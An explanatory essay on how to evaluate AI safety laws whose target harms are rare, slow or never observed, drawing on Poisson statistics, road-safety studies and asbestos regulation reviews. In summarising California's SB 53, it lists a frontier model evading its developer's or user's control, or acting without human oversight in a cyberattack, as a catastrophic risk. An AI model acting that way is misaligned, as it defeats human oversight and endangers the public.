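# Assessing AI safety rules whose harms are rare, slow or never observed

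## Why these rules are hard to evaluate

Several governments now require companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to take precautions against disasters. These include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a destructive cyberattack with nobody supervising it. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and the European Union's AI Act contains comparable duties. After some years, legislators will want to know whether their rules work. Often the law requires a fixed-term review, which is an evaluation due by a set date or at set intervals, or contains a sunset clause, under which the rule lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

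A rule that prevents catastrophes and a rule that does nothing will usually look the same at a five-year review, because catastrophes are rare enough that five years will probably pass without one in either case. The absence of deaths is therefore weak evidence on its own, both for supporters' claim that the rule worked and for opponents' claim that there was never anything to prevent.

Ex-post evaluation means judging a rule after it has taken effect, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody ever observes the second outcome, called the counterfactual, but for common harms evaluators find decent substitutes. A state that lowers its speed limit can compare its road deaths with its own figures for earlier years and with those of neighbouring states that kept the old limit. Since hundreds of people die on the roads each year, a fall of a fifth would stand out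 from ordinary variation. A rule against catastrophes gives evaluators little to compare, because no catastrophe has happened under the rule and quite possibly none would have happened without it.

A hypothetical rule costs $100 million a year. Without it, a catastrophe would occur once in 20 years on average, or roughly a 5 per cent chance in any one year. This is the base rate, meaning how often the harm would occur, per year or per use, without the rule. The rule is meant to halve the base rate, to one catastrophe in 40 years. By a five-year review, the rule has cost $500 million, all of it recorded in the accounts. Its expected benefit, if it works exactly as intended, is one-eighth of a catastrophe avoided, which no record can show.

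Years without a catastrophe still provide weak evidence that a rule works. Statisticians measure the weight of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Five years without a catastrophe are a little more probable if a rule halves the rate of catastrophes than if it does nothing, so the ratio is slightly above one.

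An evaluator who knows the cost of a rule but not its effect can use break-even analysis to work out how much harm the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. The argument then shifts to how bad the catastrophe would be and how likely it was without the rule. That likelihood, the base rate, is stipulated in the hypothetical case, but nobody can look it up for real AI rules.

### Rare, slow and unseen harms

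Harm data can be missing because the harm is rare, because it is slow, or because nobody has ever seen it. The reason matters because waiting a few more years helps in only some of these cases.

Severe accidents at nuclear power stations are the standard example of a rare harm. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima happened in 1979, 1986 and 2011, and most countries with reactors have never had an accident on that scale. A national regulator that reviewed its rules every five years would write report after report with no severe accidents to analyze. In AI, a comparable harm would be a cyberattack that a model conducts unsupervised and that costs more than a billion dollars. Cyberattacks of that size are rare, but they do happen. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which did not involve frontier models, did damage that US officials put at around $10 billion. A longer record would eventually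 include more cases, but AI models change so quickly that a record covering 40 years would mix systems with very little in common.

A review can miss slow harms, even common ones, because of latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of the harm. Mesothelioma, a cancer that mostly affects the lining of the lungs, typically appears decades after a person inhales asbestos. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in use there in 1999. Mesothelioma deaths were still rising five years later because the people dying had breathed in the fibres long before the ban, so a reviewer who simply compared deaths before and after the ban would have wrongly concluded that it had failed.

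AI may cause slow harms, but none is settled yet. For example, doctors who rely on diagnostic software may gradually lose the ability to catch its mistakes. If so, the resulting misdiagnoses would appear years after doctors began relying on the software, and an evaluator would have to distinguish them from misdiagnoses caused by staffing, training and other factors.

Some harms have no recorded cases. Something may have prevented them, they may never have been going to happen, or they may have happened without anyone noticing. NASA quarantined the astronauts of Apollo 11, 12 and 14 after they returned from the Moon, in case they carried lunar microbes that could spread on Earth. No outbreak followed, but the public health record would have looked the same if the astronauts had carried dangerous microbes and the quarantine had contained them. Studies of the lunar samples established that the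 Moon had no life, so the quarantine had not prevented an outbreak.

The AI counterpart is a mass-casualty biological attack for which a frontier model supplied the expertise. No such attack has come to light, which is consistent with at least three explanations. Developers' safeguards may have stopped people who would otherwise have succeeded, in which case repealing the rule behind those safeguards would be dangerous. The people who want to carry out such an attack may lack the laboratory skill and materials, so a model's advice would not have been enough; the rule then has no benefit, at least until laboratory work gets easier. Or someone may have tried and failed quietly, and no investigator has connected the attempt to a model, which would be a reason to spend money on detection.

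### From rule to harm

A safety rule prevents harm only if it changes what firms do, the changed conduct reduces a hazard (a condition that can cause harm), and the smaller hazard leads to less harm. For example, a rule might require firms to test models for dangerous biological knowledge before release. It works if firms run the tests and add safeguards, the released models then give would-be attackers less useful help, and fewer people die in attacks as a result.

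Different kinds of evidence cover different links in the chain from rule to harm, and each needs an added assumption to support a claim about the next link. Comparing firms under a rule with firms outside it, or the same firms before and after it, can show that behaviour changed. To conclude that the hazard fell, an evaluator must also assume that the new behaviour reduces it. That assumption may be wrong, because a company can publish a long safety document and follow it fully while its models stay as dangerous as before.

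Testers measure the hazard by attacking a model's safeguards and recording how often they get through. To estimate harm from that rate, evaluators have to assume that real attackers resemble the testers in skill and persistence, and that the model behaves in use as it did in the test.

For slow harms, evaluators often rely on intermediate measures, which lie between the firm's conduct and the final injury. A proxy indicator is a measurable stand-in for a harm that can't be measured in time. It becomes a surrogate endpoint when evaluators use it in place of the final outcome, on the claim that a change in the indicator predicts a change in the outcome. For example, trials of drugs meant to prevent strokes use blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint. The claim about prediction needs its own evidence, and a correlation between indicator and outcome is not enough, because a treatment can change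 the indicator without changing the outcome.

Near misses are events that could have caused the harm but did not. A precursor is a near miss or fault on a known path to the harm, so an analyst can estimate how likely the remaining steps were. For example, a reactor that loses its normal cooling and relies on its last backup pump has had a precursor to a meltdown, because engineers know that the pump would have had to fail next and roughly how often such pumps fail. Without a probability for the remaining steps, analysts cannot use a count of near misses to estimate how often the harm will occur. A rising count also does not prove that the danger is rising unless firms reported near misses as fully in earlier years.

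Outcome counts, such as deaths or insured losses, measure the harm itself. Crediting the rule with a low count is difficult because it requires estimating how much harm would have occurred without the rule.

Risk models and expert judgement provide no direct observation of any link between a rule and harm. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the probability of a rare accident by multiplying and adding the probabilities of the failures that lead to it. An analyst can use this method to turn a finding about hazard into an estimate of harm. The estimate can be no better than the list of failures and their probabilities, which experts supply when there is not enough data.

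The uncertainty in these assumptions compounds. Suppose a reviewer is 80 per cent confident that the rule changed conduct, 80 per cent confident that any such change reduced the hazard, and 80 per cent confident that any such reduction made catastrophe less likely. The reviewer's confidence in the whole chain should then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

### What the four laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first among the American laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as set out in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, contains the definition on which much else depends. A catastrophic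 risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
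- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The California definition deals with rare and unseen harms but hardly with slow ones, because the words "single incident" leave out harm that accumulates across many small events. It also excludes risk from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose model. To apply that exclusion, an investigator would have to work out what an attacker could have learned without the model.

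SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the same office. Most events that qualify as critical safety incidents are ones in which someone has already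 been harmed, which limits what anyone can learn from the reports about near misses.

New York's law closely resembles California's. The New York State Senate's page for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives an effective date of 1 January 2027. The legislature replaced an earlier version of the act, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments also delayed enforcement. The Senate's text of the amending bill repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk. The bill is somewhat more demanding in requiring large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the risks and to keep a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

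Illinois went further on verification. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework duty and the annual audits begin only on 1 January 2028, according to the enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditors must report on compliance and internal controls, but the act does not ask them to estimate how dangerous the models are.

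The European duties use a broader definition of harm. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. Systemic risk covers significant effects on the Union market due to a model's reach or to actual or foreseeable damage to areas such as public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars. It can include slow harms that the California definition excludes, but a reviewer must decide what counts as harm before looking for it. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure,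 and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says that threshold is under review.

| Law | Effective date | Harm threshold | Deadline for incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | 15 days from discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
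| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same as California | 72 hours from having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | No figure | "Without undue delay" |

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The state laws may not last long enough for anyone to review their results. Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of early December 2026. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).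 One of the bill's two sponsors has since called for a version that would let more protective state laws stand.

While they remain in force, the state laws regulate what firms do. A large developer risks a civil penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about its risks, misses an incident report or departs from its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. None of the three laws limits how dangerous a model may be. Firms' conduct is therefore the easiest link between the laws and any reduction in harm for a reviewer to document, but it is hard to tell whether the laws caused that conduct. According to AGORA's text of the California act, the legislature found that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice before any law required them, though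 not all reported consistently or in enough detail. A company that posted a framework in 2026 may have done so anyway.

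## Counting harms: what years without a disaster can prove

The simplest way to judge a rule against disasters is to count the disasters that happen under it. Statisticians usually describe rare events with the Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ events a year, the probability of exactly k events in t years is

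(λt)^k × e^(−λt) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). The probability of no events at all is therefore e^(−λt).

The hypothetical rule halves a base rate of one catastrophe in 20 years. Without the rule, the expected number of catastrophes in five years is λt = 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so the chance of having none is e^(−0.25), or 0.78. With the rule, λt is 0.125 and the chance is 0.88. Dividing 0.88 by 0.78 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.13. A reviewer multiplies the prior odds that the rule works by this ratio, so five years without a catastrophe would move even odds to 1.13 to 1, a probability of 53 per cent.

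| Catastrophes in five years | Probability without the rule | Probability with the rule | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the rule works, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 88% | 1.13 | 53% |
| 1 | 19% | 11% | 0.57 | 36% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 0.7% | 0.28 | 22% |

A catastrophe during the five years is stronger evidence than a quiet record, but it doesn't prove the rule ineffective. A rule that halves the risk leaves half of it, so a reviewer who began by giving the rule an even chance of working should still give it a better than one-in-three chance.

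A likelihood ratio of 10 would raise a reviewer's confidence in the rule from 50 to 91 per cent, but reaching it would take about 92 years without a catastrophe. Even a rule that worked as intended would have only a one-in-ten chance of preventing a catastrophe for that long. If the rule removed the risk altogether, five years without a catastrophe would still raise the reviewer's confidence from 50 to just 56 per cent.

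These figures leave out the opponents' view that there was never anything to prevent. If no catastrophe was possible, five quiet years were certain. Suppose a reviewer initially considers three views equally likely: the danger is real and the rule is useless, the danger is real and the rule halves it, or there is no danger. After five quiet years, their probabilities are 29, 33 and 38 per cent respectively. The reviewer's confidence that the rule works has barely changed, and the view that there is no danger has gained the most.

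### The rule of three

A reviewer may want to know how high the risk could be when no disaster has happened yet. Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If p were any higher, n trials would pass without an event less than 5 per cent of the time, so 3/n is the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval.

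Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is usually credited to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it for doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever the literature reports a complication rate of zero, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done a new operation 100 times without a death can claim only that the death rate is below 3 per cent, and a rate close to that would be alarming for many operations.

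After t years without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the rate is 3/t catastrophes a year. Five quiet years are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months. The hypothetical case assumes a rate of one catastrophe in 20 years without a rule, which the rule is supposed to reduce to one in 40. It would take 60 quiet years to bring the upper limit down to the first rate and 120 to bring it down to the second.

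Using the upper limit as a cautious estimate in a cost-benefit calculation can exaggerate a rule's value. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this kind of caution may backfire. In the hypothetical case, a rule that costs $100 million a year and prevents one catastrophe every 40 years breaks even if a catastrophe costs $4 billion. With the upper limit of 0.6 a year as the base rate, the break-even cost would drop to about $333 million, and the rule would look 12 times as cost-effective because the record was short.

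The article recommends Bayesian analysis, in which the evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the rate of catastrophes based on what was known before the data came in. Priors meant to express complete ignorance can lead to very different estimates. After five years without a catastrophe, a flat prior over all possible rates gives an average estimate of one catastrophe in five years, while another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives one in ten. The article therefore favours an informative prior, built from all available knowledge. If that knowledge is worth 20 years of observation with one catastrophe, five more years without one change the estimate from one in 20 years to one in 25. Most of the estimate still comes from the prior, but the evaluator has stated it openly, so critics can challenge it.

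### How far a car must drive

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles of test driving would show that such cars are as safe as human drivers. In 2013 Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the human death rate) without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

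That is the best case, because it assumes a perfect record. If some deaths occur and the cars are 20 per cent safer than people, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at 95 per cent confidence. That would take the 100 cars about 500 years. Detecting a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would still have to drive the same total distance.

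| What the cars must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies, Mobileye and Volvo, relied on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from an exact formula. It also matters little for a 20 per cent improvement, since a fleet covering 11 billion miles at the improved rate would have about 99 fatalities, and Kalra and Paddock say the approximation is usable when more than 30 are expected. It matters more for large improvements, to which they applied the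 same formulas. One of the RAND formulas gives roughly 500 million miles as the distance needed to show that cars had halved the death rate. Fewer than three people would be expected to die over that distance, and a bell curve describes such small numbers badly.

Kalra and Paddock knew the death rate from human driving to within a few per cent, and they could measure exposure in miles, which are already recorded. A reviewer of an AI law has neither advantage, because both the base rate of catastrophes caused by frontier models and the right unit of exposure are debatable.

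### When the rate does not stay constant

The Poisson calculation assumed a constant base rate, which is not quite true even on the roads. Kalra and Paddock note that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicle designs improved. An evaluator who compared a safety rule's results with the 1994 figure would credit the rule with lives that better cars had saved. With AI, the base rate could easily rise instead, as more people use the models and the models become more capable.

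A rule that works can look like a failure if use of AI is growing. Suppose that each use of a frontier model carries a one in 20 billion chance of catastrophe without a rule, and one in 40 billion with it. People use the models a billion times in the rule's first year, and use doubles every year, both before and after the rule begins. Over the first five years of the rule, people use the models 31 billion times, and the expected number of catastrophes is 31/40, or 0.78. In the five years before it, they used them slightly under a billion times, with an expected 0.05 catastrophes. The expected number has risen 16-fold although each use has become half as dangerous. The chance of at least one catastrophe has risen from 5 to 54 per cent, and a legislator would find it hard to believe that it would have been 79 per cent without the rule.

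The remedy is to divide harms by exposure, as the road statistics do. Knowing how much use there was also makes a record without disasters more informative. In this example, five years without a catastrophe would have a likelihood ratio of 2.2, enough to raise a probability of 50 per cent to 68 per cent. But someone has to count the uses, and for some harms the total is the wrong denominator. The risk of a biological attack depends on how many people with bad intentions try to get help, so a billion requests for recipes provide little evidence about it.

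Rising capability is harder to correct for than rising use, because a company can count requests but has no record of how dangerous this year's model would have been if the rule had never existed. Yet it matters just as much. If use stayed flat but each year's models were twice as dangerous as the last, the expected number of catastrophes would still double every year.

### Disasters of very different sizes

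So far this section has counted each catastrophe as one event, whatever its size. Many kinds of disaster have heavy-tailed severity, which means that extremely large events are rare, but a single one can outweigh all the others combined. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 risk assessment that listed 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only one, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone, and five people died. A reviewer using the data up to 2000 would have calculated an average of zero deaths per incident over 28 years. Even the full record contains no attack that killed thousands, so a reviewer could learn little from it about attacks of that size.

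When harms are heavy-tailed, a few disasters can cause most of the harm, so the number of disasters can be a poor measure of it. Imagine 100 attacks, of which 99 kill ten people each and one kills 100,000. A rule that stops half of the small attacks but not the large one prevents almost half of the attacks but only about half a per cent of the deaths. Stopping only the large attack would prevent 99 per cent of the deaths, but reduce the number of attacks by just 1 per cent. A review based on the number of attacks would therefore renew the wrong rule. Adding up deaths instead does not solve the problem, because a five-year record will probably not include the large attack, whether or not anything prevented it.

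California's definition of catastrophic risk sets a minimum size but doesn't grade events above it. Under this definition, an event that barely exceeds the minimum and one a thousand times worse would each count as one catastrophe.

### Rules that follow a disaster

Legislatures often pass safety rules just after something has gone badly wrong, which can make a useless rule look effective. An unusually bad period is usually followed by a more ordinary one (regression to the mean), because the bad luck that contributed to it is unlikely to repeat.

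Suppose 20 countries each face a constant risk of catastrophe, averaging one every 20 years. Over five years, about four or five of them will have at least one by chance. Those countries respond by passing a rule that has no effect, and the others pass none. The countries with the rule averaged 1.13 catastrophes each in the five years before it, because only countries that had just had a catastrophe passed it. Over the next five years they will average 0.25, the same as the other countries. A before-and-after comparison would make the rule appear to have cut catastrophes by 78 per cent.

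An evaluator can reduce this bias by leaving out the disaster that prompted the rule, or by using a baseline that starts well before it. In the example, the evaluator could also look at the 15 or 16 countries that passed nothing and see that their risk was the same all along. California passed SB 53 before anyone knew of a catastrophe of the kind the act defines, so the bias shouldn't affect a review of that law. It would affect a review of a law that a legislature passes in response to the first such catastrophe.

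### Why unpredictable deaths get less attention

The difficulty of counting harms may also affect how much protection people get. Economists call a life "statistical" if a decision will save or lose it but nobody knows in advance whose it is. In *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017) distinguish deaths whose number can be forecast fairly accurately from deaths that depend on an unlikely event, where most likely nobody will die. They argue that for the same number of lives at stake, society usually takes more care to protect the predictable ones.

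A road rule that saves ten people every year and a rule that removes a 1 per cent annual chance of an accident killing 1,000 both save ten lives a year on average. By a five-year review, the road rule will have saved about 50 people, and the road statistics will show something close to that. There is a 95 per cent chance that the other rule will have saved nobody.

Lipsitch and colleagues see no ethical reason to value the two groups differently. They also point out that deaths one decision-maker cannot predict may be predictable for society as a whole. A single laboratory may expect never to have a serious accident, while a government responsible for thousands of laboratories can expect several.

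One of their explanations is statistical. Low probabilities are hard to estimate, and common methods tend to underestimate them. If the hypothetical catastrophe happens once in 20 years on average without a rule, 78 per cent of five-year records will contain no catastrophe, and anyone who uses the observed frequency in those records as the estimate will get zero. The other 22 per cent will give an estimate of one in five years or more, at least four times the true rate. The errors cancel out on average, but most estimates are too low.

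Experts can disagree enormously even when they have more evidence than a short record. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, describes a dispute about the risk that such work will start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby used infection data from high-containment laboratories to estimate the risk at between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year. The virologist Ron Fouchier used the same data but allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, and no one could feasibly wait long enough to find out which is closer.

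Lack of negative feedback is a good explanation for this kind of error. A manager who cuts corners for ten years without an accident gets only reassuring feedback. In laboratory experiments, people tend to give a rare loss too much weight when they read its odds, but too little when they learn the odds from repeated choices, often because they have seldom or never seen the loss happen.

Feedback is only part of the explanation. Lipsitch and colleagues also argue that decision-makers can have rational incentives to act as if a risk were lower than it is. If a company with $1 billion in assets has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage to society is $100 million. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $1 million. It could know the probability exactly and still have an incentive to spend far too little on prevention.

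*The Problem of Prevention* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) traces insufficient care to three causes, only one of which depends on feedback. The first is that good experiences may lead people who understand a risk poorly to underestimate it and invest too little in preventing it. The second is that safety redundancies can make people careless, as when two inspectors each rely on the other to catch a fault. The third is the incentives of elected officials. A longer record of harms would correct the mistaken estimate, but it would not give an inspector or a politician a reason to take more care.

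Another possibility is that officials are following the public's preferences. Catastrophe aversion means dreading one accident that kills 1,000 people more than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. The literature review in *Catastrophe aversion* found more evidence against this attitude than for it. That removes one reason to expect extra protection against large disasters, but it does not explain why protection would fall below the level for ordinary deaths, because people who are indifferent between the two cases would want equal care in both.

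None of this work measures how much of the difference comes from missing feedback and how much from incentives. An empty record does not always lead to neglect, since NASA quarantined the Apollo crews against a harm that had never been recorded. Separating feedback from incentives matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Better estimates help people who have misjudged a risk, but people who have judged it correctly and still underspend need a different incentive. Lipsitch and colleagues call underprotection a market failure and suggest altered regulation or compulsory liability insurance, among other policies. Insurance could help with both problems because it makes more money available for damages and turns a rare loss into a yearly bill, but the insurer has to set the premium from the same empty record.

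### Where counting works

Counting works well when harms are frequent. In the essay *Science and Its Limits*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg observed that analysts could predict the number of American car deaths in 1986 very well but could not claim the same reliability for serious reactor accidents. This is because, under the Poisson model, chance typically moves a count by about the square root of its expected value. If a state expects 500 road deaths, the typical variation is about 22, so a drop of 100 is unlikely to be chance. If it expects five, the typical variation is about two, and a drop of one could easily be chance.

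A harm that is too rare to measure in one country may be frequent enough to measure across many. Suppose a reviewer knows that catastrophes occur once every 20 years on average without a rule, and wants an 80 per cent chance of showing, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rule has halved that rate. This would take about 390 years of records from a single country. Twenty similar countries with the same rule and independent risks could provide the same evidence in just under 20 years.

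Pooling can also help forecasters with places that have little or no record of their own. At a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the speaker Orlitsky described predictions of terrorist events in some 12,000 cities between 1992 and 2010. For cities with few or no events in a given year, the forecasters relied on data from the previous year, and Orlitsky said the predictions matched the actual numbers well. Such a forecast can be accurate for a large group of these cities even if nobody can tell which ones will be attacked.

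Pooling records from different jurisdictions works poorly for AI laws. A few companies sell the same models in California, New York, Illinois and Europe, so a dangerous flaw in one model exposes all four places at once, and four records without a disaster provide little more evidence than one. A precaution that a company adopts to satisfy California may also protect people in states with no law, which makes those states less useful for comparison.

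Counting harms over many years works when the hazard stays much the same or when somebody records how it changes. Road deaths meet both conditions fairly well, because mileage figures go back decades and evaluators can estimate how much of the change in deaths came from better vehicles. A count for frontier models would start in the 2020s and cover systems that differ greatly from one another.

Counting is more promising for AI's lesser harms, because they happen more often. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it takes 11 billion miles of driving to show a 20 per cent improvement in the rate of deaths, but only 65 million to show one in the rate of reported crashes. But counting lesser harms does not show how often serious ones will happen. Kalra and Paddock mention an earlier comparison of human drivers with Google's test fleet, which had driven about 1.3 million miles. The comparison suggested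 that the fleet's cars might have fewer crashes involving only property damage, but it could not show whether they would injure or kill fewer people.

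## Intermediate measures for slow harms

Asbestos disease is slow to develop but common. It causes more work-related deaths in Great Britain than anything else, over 5,500 a year according to the *Post Implementation Review of the Control of Asbestos Regulations 2012* (2017) by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator. Mesothelioma alone killed 2,538 people in 2013. A count of that size typically varies by about 50 through chance, so a fall of a tenth would be easy to see. But most of those people had inhaled the fibres in the 1960s and 1970s.

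Britain's current asbestos regulations took effect on 6 April 2012 and required a review within five years. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says asbestos disease takes 15 to 60 years to appear, with an average of about 35. On those figures, no disease from exposure under the regulations would appear before 2027, and the average case would appear around 2047. In written evidence to Parliament, HSE put the usual minimum at 20 years, which would move the first cases to 2032.

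Deaths in 2017 would therefore have been the same whether the regulations had ended all exposure or doubled it. Any number of deaths is equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio of one), so an early count provides no evidence about the regulations' effect, whereas years without an incident provide at least weak evidence about a rare harm.

### How slowly a benefit appears

The benefit does not arrive all at once when the minimum latency has passed. HSE's epidemiologists use a model in which a brief exposure adds a risk of mesothelioma

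R ∝ D × (t − 10)^k

where D is the dose, t is the number of years since the exposure and k is usually about 2 or 3. The model assumes no added risk in the first ten years. If k is 2, the risk from a given exposure is 25 times as high after 35 years as after 15, because 25² is 625 and 5² is 25.

Suppose exposure has been constant for decades and causes 2,500 deaths a year, and a new rule immediately halves exposure. If k is 2 and we count deaths up to 60 years after exposure, the benefit would appear as follows.

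| Years since the rule began | Fall in annual deaths | Deaths avoided that year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 10 |
| 30 | 3.2% | 80 |
| 40 | 10.8% | 270 |
| 60 | 50% | 1,250 |

This example somewhat exaggerates the delay because it ignores people who die of something else first and fibres that the lungs clear. Still, after 20 years the rule would be preventing ten deaths a year, far too few to distinguish from the ordinary variation of about 50.

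### What HSE measured instead of deaths

In the 2017 review, HSE's epidemiologists used mesothelioma deaths up to 2013 to reconstruct past asbestos exposure. They found strong evidence that exposure peaked in the 1960s and fell rapidly in the 1970s, but they called its level since the mid-1980s "essentially undetermined". Two different histories fitted the deaths acceptably, one in which exposure stopped falling in 1984 and another in which it had almost disappeared by 2000. Extended to 2050, the first leads to about 268,000 deaths from asbestos-related cancer this century and the second to 185,000.

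To choose between such histories, HSE needed evidence about exposure, the step between the rule and the disease. Its epidemiologists used airborne fibre levels for different groups of workers and the wider population to estimate that exposure in 2000 was 4.2 per cent of its 1964 peak. They acknowledged that the uncertainty was probably considerable, so they checked the estimate against a different kind of measurement.

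Researchers counted asbestos fibres in lung tissue from patients treated for lung cancer or a collapsed lung. Blue and brown asbestos fibres stay in the lungs for a very long time, so the count reflects a person's past exposure decades before any disease appears. People born later had fewer fibres on average. For people born up to 1965, who were old enough to compare, the fall in fibres closely matched a fall in mesothelioma deaths before the age of 50.

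HSE then calculated how many fibres each history of exposure should have left in the lungs. Its preferred history, a steady decline from 1980 to 2000, matched the lung samples better than a history with no decline. When the epidemiologists assumed that children and teenagers had more exposure than in the model, an even faster decline matched best. Either way, the samples made it implausible that exposure had stopped falling.

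HSE also looked at how people behaved. Surveys of asbestos removal workers between 1988 and 2004 showed a shift towards wetting the material before stripping it, which reduces dust. Firms and building managers gave their views in workshops, focus groups and a survey, and HSE examined its enforcement records.

The review concluded that lower exposure between 1980 and 2015 would prevent 25,700 cancer deaths between 2001 and 2100. HSE did not attribute all of these prevented deaths to the regulations. The fibre counts support the claim that exposure fell, but they cannot show how much of the fall was due to the law rather than to voluntary precautions, the removal of the worst materials and the end of new asbestos use.

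Some of the more specific estimates relied on assumptions about the law's effect. HSE estimated that a duty on building owners to manage asbestos, introduced in 2004, had prevented up to 3,000 of the deaths. It assumed that high compliance would halve exposure, as the government had assumed in its impact assessment before the duty began. The estimate therefore cannot be used to test whether that assumption was right.

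For the future, HSE compared continued precautions with a scenario in which everyone stopped taking them in 2016. The difference was 50,500 deaths over a century, worth £28.8 billion. HSE admitted that nobody would expect this to happen. When it instead assumed that precautions would weaken over ten years, the difference fell to 19,300 deaths and £10.6 billion.

The *Second Post Implementation Review of the Control of Asbestos Regulations 2012* (Mitchell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2022) reused the 2017 model for deaths and collected new evidence mainly about costs. It recommended keeping the regulations and estimated their net value to society at £16.3 billion. Its survey had 1,850 self-selected respondents. Of those who answered the question, 90 per cent agreed that the regulations provided a framework for preventing or reducing exposure. This is useful evidence about whether people understand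 and accept the rules, but respondents could not report how many fibres they had inhaled.

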